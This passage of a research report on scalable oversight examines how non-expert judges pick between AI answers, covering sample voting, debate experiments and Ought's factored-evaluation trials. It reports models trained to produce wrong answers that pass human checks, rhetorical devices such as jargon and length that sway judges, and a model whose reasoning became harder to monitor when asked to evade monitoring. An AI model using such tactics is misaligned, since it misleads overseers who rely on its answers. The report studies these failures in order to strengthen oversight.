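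She can still check the parts that don't require background knowledge. A sample may contradict itself, get a sum wrong or misquote a document that she can open. Such mistakes are evidence about the answer itself, so they can help her choose between two samples from the same author. But training can produce answers that pass her checks and are still wrong, as with Wen and colleagues' programs.

### Agreement across many samples

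Two samples cannot have different credentials, but a judge can draw a hundred more and see which answer is more common. This resembles asking a hundred other experts. Goldman explained when such a count is useful.

His example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If the guru accepts a claim *H*, learning that a thousand followers accept it too tells the novice nothing new. Goldman showed this with Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change the probability of a claim. When experts X and Y both believe *H*, the odds that *H* is true should be multiplied by

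[P(X believes *H* | *H* true) / P(X believes *H* | *H* false)] × [P(Y believes *H* | X believes *H*, *H* true) / P(Y believes *H* | X believes *H*, *H* false)].

The first bracket is the weight of X's opinion, and the second is what Y's opinion adds to it. If Y follows X blindly, Y agrees whether *H* is true or false, so both probabilities in the second bracket are 1 and Y's opinion adds nothing. It also adds nothing if Y agrees with 40% of X's claims, true or false. Y's agreement counts only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right. This could happen because Y ran a separate experiment, or because Y looked for weaknesses in X's reasons and found none.

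In *When experts disagree*, Coady replied that the principle behind this argument isn't true in general and that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's agreement can count, for example, if he chose his guru carefully from among many, because that choice provides some evidence about the guru. This kind of exception wouldn't apply to samples from a model, because they don't choose the model they come from.

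Samples from one model are not quite like blind followers, since they can disagree. Suppose that on 70% of questions a model gives the right answer in 80% of its samples. On the other 30% it has a misconception, and 80% of its samples give the same wrong answer. The judge sees two possible answers and cannot tell which kind of question she has. A single sample is then right 62% of the time. When two samples agree they are right 68% of the time, and when three agree they are right 69% of the time. Even with a thousand samples, her chance of choosing correctly can't exceed 70%, because by then she knows what the model usually answers but not whether it has a misconception.

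Counting samples therefore removes errors that vary from one draw to the next, but it makes errors that the samples share more consistent. On the questions with the misconception, a single sample is right 20% of the time, while the majority is almost never right. For the judge in this report, the count is most useful when it is lopsided, and an even split doesn't help her choose.

Krumdick and colleagues also used voting, taking the majority verdict from five runs of the same model. Agreement with the human markers was still poor on questions the model couldn't answer, so voting clearly didn't make up for the missing knowledge. The experiment doesn't show how much voting helped, because the researchers didn't compare the majority verdicts with single runs.

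Training can also make a model's answers agree whether or not they are correct. In the critics' rerun of Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, the trained model nearly always chose the same answer letter, so drawing more samples would have shown almost perfect agreement but given no information about the passage.

Asking models from several developers should help more, as long as their errors differ. Goldman pointed out that two people in the same field are often influenced by a third person, even if neither has influenced the other. Models trained on much of the same text may have a similar problem.

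### Do jurors notice the weaker expert?

Jurors regularly have to decide between experts whose field they don't know. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court treated testimony from an opposing expert as a safeguard against unreliable science. The second expert is supposed to point out flaws in the first one's evidence so that jurors give it less weight.

Psychologists tested this with mock jurors who read a trial transcript. The researchers varied the quality of the research behind the defence expert's testimony. The prosecution either had no expert, had one who gave standard testimony, or had one who specifically addressed the defence expert's methods. If opposing testimony works as the Court assumed, it should damage the credibility of bad research more than that of good research.

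Jurors who heard an opposing expert became more sceptical of all the expert testimony but were no better at noticing flaws in it. They also returned more guilty verdicts than jurors who heard only the defence expert, whether or not the defence expert's testimony was valid and whether or not the opposing expert discussed its methods. In *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, Levett ran three further studies to find out why the safeguard can fail.

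A later experiment had a more encouraging result. Its 155 mock jurors considered a sexual assault case in which a forensic witness made invalid claims about a hair comparison. Testimony from a defence expert led to more not-guilty verdicts, while the trial judge's instructions made no difference. The researchers concluded that the defence expert had taught the jurors the limits of the evidence. However, because the forensic testimony was invalid, jurors who had simply become suspicious of it would have reached the same verdicts. To separate learning from suspicion, an experiment also needs a case where the first expert is right and the opponent is wrong.

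The earlier experiment included such a comparison, and its result is more worrying for training on a judge's picks. A juror who distrusts both experts can rely on the other evidence or the burden of proof, but a judge comparing two answers must pick one even if she believes neither. If she has no sense of which is weaker, her choice will depend on something other than correctness.

### Style, length and speaking order

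In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured some of the things that can decide which answer a judge picks. They used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, and both had instructions to keep to the facts of the story. In this hidden-text set-up, the participants had not read the story and learned about the case only from the debaters.

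The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit one of four weaknesses in human judgement and left the other side's unchanged. The anchoring version moved information that side had already introduced, because people tend to cling to what they hear first. Other versions added length, professional-sounding jargon with no extra content, or logical fallacies such as a false choice between two options. The researchers gave each device to the culprit's accuser in some debates and to the innocent suspect's accuser in others. There were 68 debates in total, including four plain ones for comparison.

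Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a suspect, earning a $0.50 bonus if they chose the culprit. The devices moved the choice towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. This is half the effect of switching a device from the second speaker to the first, which raised the first speaker's share by about 17 points. If the debate is otherwise evenly matched, a shift of 8.6 points adds about 0.35 to the log-odds in the logistic model of the previous section. In that model's illustration, a correct answer added only 0.2.

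| Device | Shift towards the side using it | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Extra length | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |

None of the devices had a statistically significant effect by itself, and there was no evidence that any worked better than the others. Only a fraction of the participants saw each device, so the experiment could easily have missed real differences. The result for length is also hard to interpret because the longer version contained an extra supporting reason. Participants who found it more convincing may have been responding to that reason rather than to the number of words.

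The researchers showed each rewritten debate to six language models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the side using the device and none moved away. Debates that failed were rewritten again. The 8.6-point figure therefore covers only devices that had already worked on at least one model, and a random piece of jargon would probably do less. But training on a judge's picks also selects for what works, and it can repeat the selection many more times. Liu and colleagues told their models which devices to use and did not test whether models would discover them through training.

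Speaking order seems to have mattered about as much. Participants were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% of the time when that side spoke second. So the first speaker won 63% of the time when accusing the right person and 59% of the time when accusing the wrong one, and whether the accusation was true seems to have made little difference. If the two groups were about the same size, participants found the culprit about 52% of the time overall. The same side always spoke first in a given story, so the evidence in particular stories could explain some of this pattern.

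After choosing a suspect, participants answered questions about bias in the debate, and 88 correctly identified which side was using a device. Those 88 had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the device may have made them less likely to choose that side. But because the questions came after the choice, people who had already rejected a side may also have been more willing to call it biased.

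Among participants who explained their choice, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on other things, such as motive or opportunity. Telling every judge to look at the physical evidence might therefore help, but Liu and colleagues did not test this. Even a novice knows what counts as physical evidence in a detective story, though it is less obvious what the equivalent would be for someone reading two answers about quantum chemistry.

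### When a judge does not need to be able to produce the answer

Film critics can judge camerawork without operating a camera, and wine critics rate wines they could not make. The INSEAD working paper *Can You Judge without Doing?* uses these examples when it examines whether and when evaluating something requires experience of producing it. The question comes from a worry that students who never write code may become unable to judge the code an AI model writes for them.

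How well a judge chooses depends partly on whether the finished work shows everything that matters to its quality. She always has to know what to look for, and if the work doesn't show everything, she also needs information about how someone made it. She may be able to get what she needs from other people, or only by doing the work herself. The paper predicts that people who stop producing will lose their ability to judge only when they can't get what they need from others.

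This helps explain why critics can judge things they can't make, while Krumdick and colleagues' model judges did poorly on questions they couldn't answer. A wine critic has spent years tasting wine and comparing opinions with people who know it. The model judges had no such help on the questions they got wrong. When they were given an expert's answer, they could judge work they couldn't have produced.

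The paper suggests a different remedy for each situation. Where people can see quality in the finished work, they can practise judging in simulations. A judge of contradictory answers could mark many past pairs and learn after each one which answer was correct. This might improve her judgement a good deal, but she would be learning from questions that somebody could already answer. The signs of a good answer to those questions may not carry over to harder ones, or to a model that has learned to imitate those signs.

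When the quality of work depends on how someone produced it, the remedy is to document the process. This partly applies to the Habakkuk answers, because a short answer doesn't show whether its writer reported the article faithfully. Quotations with their positions in the text would help. A model can write out its reasoning, but the judge then has to trust that reasoning too. In tests that explicitly asked Astra to evade monitoring, OpenAI found that its written reasoning was harder to monitor than the previous model's.

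If neither remedy is feasible, the paper recommends that judges calibrate their judgement by doing a modest amount of the work themselves. A programmer who mostly reviews a model's code could still write some of her own, but the non-experts who scored 34% on GPQA would first have to learn a good part of graduate physics or chemistry.

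## How does factored evaluation break the choice into smaller ones?

A non-expert can't learn graduate physics before choosing between two answers, but she may be able to judge a small part of the argument for one of them. Factored evaluation relies on this by letting her ask the experts subquestions. The experts may lie when they answer these too, so other judges assess those answers in the same way, until the questions are small enough for someone to choose between the answers directly.

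### The procedure

The judge starts with the root question and two answers. She can pick an answer or write a subquestion. If she writes a subquestion, two experts answer it and a new judge decides between their answers. The new judge sees only the subquestion and its two answers, and may ask subquestions too. The winning answer goes back to the first judge, who then picks an answer to the root question or asks another subquestion.

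```
JUDGE(question, answer 1, answer 2):
    while the judge cannot tell which answer is better:
        the judge writes a subquestion
        two experts answer it
        a new judge runs JUDGE(subquestion, their two answers)
        the first judge reads the winning answer
    the judge picks an answer
    its author earns 1 and the other expert earns 0
    return the picked answer
```

The procedure ends only if some judges can choose an answer without asking subquestions. In Ought's trials each judge could ask at most six, but that limit alone doesn't guarantee an end, because each subquestion could lead to six more.

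A new judge knows nothing about the questions above hers, so each subquestion has to make sense alone. A judge who wants to ask "How strong is that argument?" must include the argument. But nobody needs to understand the whole subject, and a judge's opinion on the root question can't influence how she assesses a step. In a debate, by contrast, the judge usually reads the whole exchange before picking a winner, as Ought (2020) points out.

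Separating the steps may make a judge less accurate. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) compared language models that answered each subquestion in a fresh context with models that wrote out their reasoning in one continuous text. Across four question-answering tasks, separate contexts produced reasoning that better reflected how the model had reached its answer, but continuous text produced more accurate answers. Those models are now old and were answering questions rather than judging answers, so the result is only weak evidence of how separation would affect a judge.

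### Laser eye surgery

Ought used the question about laser eye surgery to show how a judge can get from a question she can't assess to one she can. If two experts disagree about what people discuss on Reddit, for example, she can read the posts.

| Question | Two possible answers | How the judge chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Should I have the surgery or keep wearing glasses? | No, the risks are too great; yes, it saves money and time | Uses answers to the questions below |
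| What factors should I consider? | Fraud, mutations and so on; appearance, effectiveness and so on | Uses answers to the question below and others like it |
| What factors do the ten most relevant Reddit posts discuss? | Appearance, cost, risk of complications; fraud, cancer risk | Reads the posts |

The question about factors connects the other two. At first the judge can't tell which list of factors is better, so she asks which factors the Reddit posts discuss and which ones the most recent clinical trial mentions, and compares both lists with the answers. Once she has a good list, she can ask how surgery and glasses compare on each factor, and then what she should decide given those comparisons. These questions may need subquestions of their own. When she returns to the original yes and no, she can use what she has learned to judge them, instead of relying only on how they sound.

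The example also shows that a subquestion can be easy to check and still not help. The posts show what people discuss, which may differ from what matters. If many of them worry about a complication that almost never happens, an accurate summary will mislead the judge. The clinical trial offers some protection against this. The experts could also disagree about which ten posts are most relevant. Neither the posts nor the trial can settle how she should weigh risk against convenience, so she has to decide that herself, or the experts have to know her preferences.

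### The Habakkuk question as a tree

On Project Habakkuk, the judge has to decide whether the ice ship had fundamental problems or could have worked if military commanders had not opposed it. Stuhlmüller followed one line of subquestions down to two quotations from the article. Put together, his steps look like this:

- **Root question:** According to the article, could Project Habakkuk have worked?
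  - **What is the best argument that it could have worked?** The television programme *MythBusters* showed that people can build a boat out of pykrete.
  - **How strong is that argument?** One expert answers that it is strong, and the other that some claims refute it.
    - **If the *MythBusters* team doubted that pykrete would work at scale, does that refute the argument?** Yes.
    - **Did they doubt it?** One expert quotes a passage saying that pykrete was bulletproof. The other quotes a passage saying that the team built a small boat but doubted that anyone could build an aircraft carrier.

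The judge who receives the last question can answer it without knowing anything about ships or the war. She only has to see that the passage about the aircraft carrier answers the question and the passage about bullets doesn't. Because the quotations are genuine, she doesn't have to trust either expert.

Stuhlmüller's demonstration stopped at this choice, so the steps from here to the root are our own illustration. The judge assessing the argument's strength would learn that the team did doubt the large version and that this refutes the argument, so she would pick the answer that there are claims refuting it. The root judge would then know that the best argument for the commanders answer is weak. She still couldn't choose between the two answers, because the best argument for the other one might be even weaker.

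In this illustration, she therefore asks for the best argument that the project had fundamental problems. The winning answer is that a pykrete ship would slowly sag without a refrigeration plant. She asks how strong this argument is, and one expert replies that the ship could have carried one. A lower-level judge asks whether the people running the project thought the full-sized ship was practical, and the honest expert quotes the board's conclusion that it was not. The root judge can now choose the answer that the project had fundamental problems, although she has never read the article and has seen only a few sentences from other people.

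One of these subquestions asks for the best argument for the wrong answer. An honest expert has to give the strongest one he can, even though he knows the conclusion is false. If he gave a weak one to help the right answer, the root judge would learn little from seeing it fail.

### Why honest answers should pay

The case for factored evaluation starts with the judges at the bottom. If they reliably pick the accurate quotation, an expert who cares only about his reward does best by supplying it. A model trained on many such picks learns to quote accurately. Judges one level up then receive true answers to their subquestions. If those answers are enough for them to pick correctly, honest answers earn the most reward at their level too, and the same reasoning continues by induction up to the root.

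The argument requires that an expert's reward for answering a subquestion depend only on the verdict on that answer. If he also earned something whenever the commanders answer won at the root, he would have a reason to misreport what the *MythBusters* team thought, even at some risk of losing the smaller reward for the subquestion. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, draw a similar contrast between debate and their method, iterated amplification. In a debate, the agents who defend an answer to the root question also answer the subquestions, whereas in iterated amplification an independent copy of the model answers each one.

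The argument also assumes that good subquestions exist and that the judge can think of them. They are easy to find for the Habakkuk question, but some conclusions rest on many pieces of weak evidence. *AI safety via debate* suggests that an expert could summarize such evidence and let an opponent challenge any part of the summary. This works if the pieces combine by something as simple as addition, but it may not work in general. A judge who can't think of a subquestion can ask the experts how to choose, but then she has to assess their advice.

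The judges at the bottom also have to be reliable. When the dispute is about hidden text, they can end up comparing two quotations. When the judge lacks background, there may be no quotation that settles the matter, and the last step may be an inference containing words she doesn't know. *AI safety via debate* describes a hypothetical dispute about a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. The experts narrow the dispute down to one inference. They agree that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique, but they disagree about whether the free functor is therefore unique. A judge who has no idea what a functor is can still see that the conclusion follows.

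*AI safety via debate* expects readers to feel uneasy about this example. It asks whether people are good at checking statements full of unfamiliar words, and whether an expert could slip in a flaw that the opponent misses. Even a valid inference needs true premises to establish its conclusion, and the judge in the ice-cube problem couldn't assess the premise about the air bubble. If both experts accept a false premise, no judge will be asked to check it.

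Finally, subquestions help only if some expert can find the flaw in a false answer and show it to a judge.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose the root pick depends on a chain of five picks, including the root judge's own, and each judge makes a mistake 10% of the time. All five are right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The root pick is right slightly more often, because two mistakes can cancel. If a false answer from below always reverses the pick above it, the root pick is right 66% of the time. The average reward for being right instead of wrong is 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the chance that the pick is right. This is 0.8 at each step when the information from below is true, but 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, at the root.

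Ought proposed giving the same subtask to several people and letting them vote. If three judges make mistakes independently, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

If three judges vote independently at each of the five steps and the majority decides, the error per step falls from 10% to 2.8%, and the chance that the whole chain is right rises to 0.972⁵ = 87%. The advantage of a correct root answer rises from 0.33 to about 0.75. This takes 15 judges if the three at each step see the same information from below. If each judge asked her own subquestion and started her own chain, it would take 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 judges.

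Voting, like counting a model's samples, removes only the mistakes that judges don't share. If the 10% error rate comes entirely from steps that fool every judge, the majority is wrong on those steps too, and the five-step chain is still fully right only 59% of the time. If instead 5% of steps fool every judge and independent mistakes make up the rest of the 10%, a majority of three has an error rate of 5.8% per step, and the chain is fully right 74% of the time. Adding more judges couldn't raise this above 0.95⁵ = 77%.

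People seem to share some errors. When Ought asked participants how likely individual steps in arguments about film reviews were to be true, the average rating was above 50% for most steps, even those whose claims were false. Averaging the ratings of more people would not remove this tendency to believe. Ought instead used ratings near the sceptical end of the range and rejected the whole argument if any step fell below a threshold. This rule accepts fewer false claims but also rejects more true ones.

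*AI safety via debate* suggests a majority vote as one remedy for belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. The vote should help only when the voters start with different beliefs.

These calculations are pessimistic in one respect: they assume that one of the two answers is always wrong, as in Ought's trials, where one expert was always trying to deceive. During training, both answers may be right, and then either choice is correct. If a model answers a subquestion correctly 95% of the time and its two samples are independent, a judge who is 90% reliable when only one answer is right will choose a correct answer 98.8% of the time. If the model had a misconception about the subquestion, this advantage would disappear, because both samples would tend to be wrong together.

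### How large the tree gets

If every judge above the bottom asks *b* subquestions and there are *d* levels below the root, the number of questions is

1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*^*d*.

With three subquestions per judge, a tree with two levels of subquestions has 13 questions in total. Five levels give 364, which would take about 60 hours of judging at ten minutes each. With six subquestions per judge, Ought's limit, five levels give 9,331. Having three judges vote on each question triples the work. A larger tree also gives judges more chances to make a mistake. If judges pick wrongly 10% of the time, the chance that all 13 picks in the small tree are right is 25%, or 69% with voting.

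Real trees can be smaller because a judge stops as soon as she can choose. The experts can also help by showing where they disagree, so that she follows one path instead of exploring the whole tree. *AI safety via debate* illustrates this with prime numbers. Suppose an expert claims that there are 78,500 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. A judge who checked every number would have to check almost a million.

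The expert has to say how many of the primes lie in each half of the range. If the two figures add up to the false total of 78,500, at least one of them is false, and an opponent points out a false one. The expert then divides that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge, who has only had to do some addition until then, checks whether it is prime. The opponent has good reason to challenge a false figure each time, since the expert could successfully defend a true one.

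This resembles an interactive proof, in which a verifier with little computing power questions a much more powerful prover who may lie. *AI safety via debate* uses the theory of computation to estimate how much a judge can gain from such an exchange. It treats her as an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the question, for example with its square or cube. Working alone, she can solve the problems in the class P. If she is given solutions to check, she can handle the class NP, which is thought to be larger. By judging a debate between perfect players, she can handle PSPACE, which covers every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving it takes exponentially many steps.

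The same class can be defined by a procedure that keeps calling itself on subproblems, to a polynomial depth. *AI safety via debate* therefore expects debate and iterated amplification to have similar power in theory, and factored evaluation uses the same kind of recursion. But the result assumes a judge who never makes a mistake and players with unlimited computing power, and the paper calls the comparison an analogy.

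How much the players can compute matters even if the judge is perfect. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) write in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the original framework assumed an honest player could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. No real expert could do that on a large problem. They designed new debate rules under which the honest player needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest player who can use exponentially many. Their rules also cover systems that behave partly at random, which the original method for checking simulations could not handle. This makes it more plausible that an expert could do the work needed to expose a false answer, though a theorem about formal verification can't establish that a person will understand the expert's case against it.

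### Judging answers instead of producing them

Ought first tried to break down the task itself, an approach it called factored generation. Given the question "What are all of the nouns in the sentence below?", participants divided the work, delegated the parts and assembled a list. In factored evaluation, the judge decides which of two proposed answers is better. Ought switched to this approach in March 2019 for four reasons.

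If experts can already give good answers, nobody needs to rebuild those answers from small pieces. Developers can train a model in whatever way works best, as long as somebody can judge its answers. This is a considerable advantage, because a model might find the answer by a method that no person could have broken into steps.

Ought also argued that checking is often easier than doing. Solving a Sudoku can take a long time, but anyone can check a completed grid. It is unclear how far this applies to the judge's problem, because Krumdick and colleagues' model judges did poorly on questions they couldn't answer themselves.

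Another reason Ought switched to factored evaluation was that factored generation needed extremely large trees for any interesting task. Ought considered letting experts fill in whole branches and having participants work only on the hardest ones. An adversary could choose those branches and win by finding a place where the breakdown failed. This method was already close to factored evaluation. Switching didn't remove the problem, however, since Ought's evaluation trees also grew large.

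The last reason is that a model in training needs to know which mistakes are worse. Factored generation gives it demonstrations to copy, but these don't rank the ways it can fall short of them. For example, a demonstration that lists five nouns doesn't show whether leaving one out is worse than adding a verb. A judge can compare the two flawed lists and say which is better, and her choice can serve as the reward. This is probably the most important of the four reasons for the problem in this report, because the two answers already exist and the developers need a better way to choose between them. Ought still expected a finished system to combine both approaches, or to use something else with the advantages of each.

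### Iterated amplification

Factored evaluation comes from earlier work on iterated amplification, which Christiano and colleagues proposed as a way to train models on tasks that people can neither perform nor judge. A person, *H*, answers a question with help from several copies of a model, *X*. *H* asks subquestions, the copies answer them, and after a fixed number of these exchanges *H* answers the original question. Christiano and colleagues call this combination of *H* and the copies Amplify^*H*(*X*). *X* then learns to give the same answers as the group.

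At first the model's answers are random, so they don't help *H*. The model learns to copy the simple answers that *H* can give alone. *H* can then use those to answer slightly harder questions, and the model learns the new answers too. Researchers use the term "distillation" for the step in which one model learns to do the work of the group. The finished model answers directly, without building a tree.

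This also prevents much of the tree's growth during training. Each round breaks a question down only once, because the model has already learned to answer the smaller questions. But if the model learned a wrong answer in an earlier round, it may pass that answer up the tree without anyone examining it again.

The main assumption is that a person can coordinate several copies of the model to do better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a public transport system. Copies of the model could estimate the costs, identify which groups of passengers each design would serve badly, and look for risks, while the person decides how to weigh the results. The division of labour need not be efficient, because the model can still learn from the combined work of ten copies even if it is only 10% better than what one copy can do.

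*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls it imitative amplification when the model copies the group's answers. In another version, the group assesses the model's answer, and that assessment becomes the reward. Ought describes factored evaluation as effectively the same as this second version, which is amplification with reinforcement learning as the distillation step.

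William_S (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, spelled out how such training would work. The model draws an answer *x* to a question *y* from its probabilities. A group built from copies of the model then answers "How good is answer *x* to *y*?", and training changes the model's parameters in the direction

(the group's rating of *x*) × ∇ log *P*(*x*),

where *P*(*x*) is the probability the model gave to *x*, and ∇ log *P*(*x*) is the direction of change that would make *x* more likely. The higher the rating, the harder this update pushes towards *x*. Ought's judge compares two answers instead of rating one, but in both cases the result of the subquestions becomes the reward. William_S argued that, given unlimited computation and perfect distillation, copying and reward would lead to the same answers, provided that the person being copied could search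 through all possible answers for the one the group rated highest. In practice, he thought copying might learn faster from good human demonstrations, and reward might do better when the demonstrations were poor or hard to reproduce.

Christiano and colleagues tested the copying version on five artificial tasks. In one, the model received a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to predict where an item would end up after dozens of shuffles. Finding the result of 2*k* shuffles only requires working out *k* shuffles and then applying another *k* to the result. The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to break questions down, while ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers.

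Accuracy fell slightly with each additional level of subquestions, since a correct answer at one level requires several correct answers at the level below. But the model still learned to answer questions that needed several levels, so the accumulated errors were manageable in these tasks.

The tasks favoured the method. A program written by the researchers replaced the person and always knew a good way to divide the question. For the smallest questions, the program received facts guaranteed to be correct, much as Ought's judges received genuine quotations. Nobody was trying to deceive it. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can break down real questions, which is the task Ought gave its participants.

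## What happened when factored evaluation was tried?

In 2019 Ought had people play the procedure as a game, using reviews from the music magazine Pitchfork. The root question was what the reviewer thought of the album. Two experts read the whole review and gave different answers, one honest and the other meant to mislead. The judge could read at most 650 characters, about a hundred words, so she never saw the whole review. She could ask up to six questions, and the experts could lie about anything except the quotations and their positions in the text.

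Ought wanted judges to pick the honest answer consistently, even against a very strong malicious expert. It reported that it had not yet shown this. It gave no figure for how often the honest expert won, so judges may have done much better than chance or no better.

Ought had hoped players would discover good ways of asking questions as they tried to win. Some useful tactics appeared, but many depended on the rules of the game or on the text being a music review. Ought concluded that a few people, preferably with some knowledge of probability and logic, would need to spend a concentrated period working on strategies. This is a problem for the argument that answering honestly is advantageous, which depends on the judge being able to think of good subquestions. Ought's participants found the task difficult despite practice and feedback, and so did its own staff.

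Claim Validation, by Erol Can Akbaba, was one of four strategies that seemed worth developing. The judge splits each answer into separate claims, asks for evidence for each, and has the experts argue about whose evidence is better. For example, if an answer was that the reviewer admired the singing but found the record too long, each claim would need its own quotation.

In Liam Donovan's Malicious Credences, the judge asks the experts how likely each answer is to be the better one and which parts of each answer are likely to mislead her. She also asks for the evidence that should change her mind the most. A malicious expert can invent his probabilities, so they help only if the judge can find flaws in the evidence behind them.

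Paul Christiano and William Saunders proposed that the judge always ask the experts what procedure to use, and then follow it. Another judge then has to choose between two proposed procedures, and that choice may be just as hard as the original one.

In Saunders's Factored Justification and Mati Roy's similar Factored Explanation, the experts write a complete argument for each answer before anyone asks a question, using a standard format with several layers. The judges then check the two arguments. Ought thought that none of the four strategies was sufficient alone.

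The trees also grew too large. In an extreme case, one ran for over two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments shared among 22 people, and still had no answer at the root. No one can tell from an unfinished tree whether a strategy leads to the right answer.

Ought responded with a rule called Most Interesting Branch. The two experts agree to explore a single path down the tree, and each accepts the other's answers everywhere else. A full tree with six subquestions per judge and five levels below the root has 9,331 questions, while a single path through it has six. This works well when the dispute depends on one point, as in the example about counting primes. If the case against the wrong answer consists of many small points, a single path tests only one of them.

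### Arguments about film reviews

Ought's staff then took over designing the strategies and began with very small trees. In January 2020 Ought published the results of a new experiment as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. As in Factored Justification, experts wrote the arguments in advance and judges checked them. The judges in this experiment asked no questions.

An expert read a randomly chosen Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it. The expert had to be at least 90% confident that the claim was true, or equally confident that it was false. One claim was "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert supported the claim with subclaims and each subclaim with quotations. A second expert, who had also read the review, tried to undermine each step but could use only quotations.

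Each argument came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotations for and against it. Depth 2 added subclaims, which divided the argument into about four steps on average, and each judge saw only one step. Some judges estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all its subclaims were true. Others estimated how likely a subclaim was to be true given its quotations.

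An argument passed only if every step passed. At least four people rated each step, and Ought combined their ratings by taking a percentile. For example, if four judges rate a step 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, so the step fails if the threshold is 20%, even though the average rating is 25%.

The main analysis covered 2,722 judgements and 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. The judges assessed one claim at a time instead of choosing between two answers, and they did not have to think of subquestions. The experiment therefore tested only one part of factored evaluation, whether people who see a single step can tell if it is sound.

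The claims alone gave judges no useful information. The median rating was 50% for both true and false claims. When participants had to say whether each claim was true or false, they judged 20 of the 51 claims in the full set correctly. Random guessing would produce a score this low about 8% of the time, so the result is consistent with guessing.

Ought measured precision (the share of accepted claims that are true), recall (the share of true claims accepted) and accuracy (the share of all verdicts that are right). It cared most about not accepting false claims, so for each depth it chose the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall while keeping precision above 80%.

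| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The depth-2 figures let us estimate how much this would help a judge choose between two answers. Suppose one answer is a true claim from this set and the other is a false one. The judge picks the claim that passes, and tosses a coin if both pass or both fail. Since 42% of true claims pass and 4% of false ones do, she picks the true answer 69% of the time. An expert is therefore about 38 percentage points more likely to be picked when giving the true answer than when giving the false one.

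This estimate is optimistic because Ought chose the settings after seeing the data. At depth 2, Ought used the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%. With seven or eight ratings per step, the 1st percentile is close to the lowest rating, so a single very sceptical judge could get an argument rejected. Other settings gave worse results. The last column below applies the same coin-toss rule to the numbers of claims these figures imply.

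| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Value of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.09 |

Rejecting every claim would give an accuracy of 0.51, so the last setting is hardly better than not reading the arguments. The settings matter this much because judges disagreed widely about the same steps. But they did notice problems in some of the arguments for false claims. Nine false claims had a step whose 25th-percentile rating was below 25%, compared with one true claim.

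The case for factored evaluation depends on larger trees letting judges settle harder questions, and the experiment did not show this. Judges accepted one fewer false claim at depth 2 than at depth 1, which could easily be chance. Some depth-2 judges also saw more text, up to 400 characters of subclaims, while depth-1 judges saw 200 characters of supporting quotations. Ought employees who knew the experiment's purpose wrote both the claims and the arguments, and they were told to choose claims that suited a depth-2 tree. Results could be worse for claims chosen independently.

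### Missing and scattered evidence

Ought examined the mistakes made using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. It counted nine false claims that passed, although the precision in the table implies eight. In eight of the nine, the judges had missed that part of the claim was unsupported.

One of these claims was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had reached audiences around the world even though China had banned the film. The expert gave four subclaims:

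- The reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about Chinese history.
- The reviewer emphasises the film's criticism of Chinese Communism.
- The reviewer describes the film's politically charged reception.
- The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

If all four claims are true, the film is political and the reviewer is pleased that it is spreading. But the claims don't establish that the reviewer is pleased because of its politics. The reviewer is actually excited that the film's artistic view of history is spreading.

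Checking the subclaims separately would not have exposed this mistake, because it lies in the step from the subclaims to the main claim. To catch it, the judge had to notice that evidence was missing. The opposing expert couldn't point this out, because he could reply only with quotations and no quotation described the flaw. Requiring genuine quotations stops experts from inventing evidence but not from drawing conclusions the evidence doesn't support.

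Ought suggested letting the opponent make his own claims, with supporting quotations and rebuttals. He could then say that none of the four subclaims gives the reason for the reviewer's excitement. This seems likely to help here, since the judge could check the objection by rereading the subclaims. Ought had not tried this change when it published the results.

Another kind of mistake occurred when the evidence was scattered through a review. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which could describe teenagers. The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, as various remarks in the review suggested, including one that a character was a college graduate.

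If *S* is the false claim, *q* the quotation supporting it and *t* the full review, Ought described such cases as

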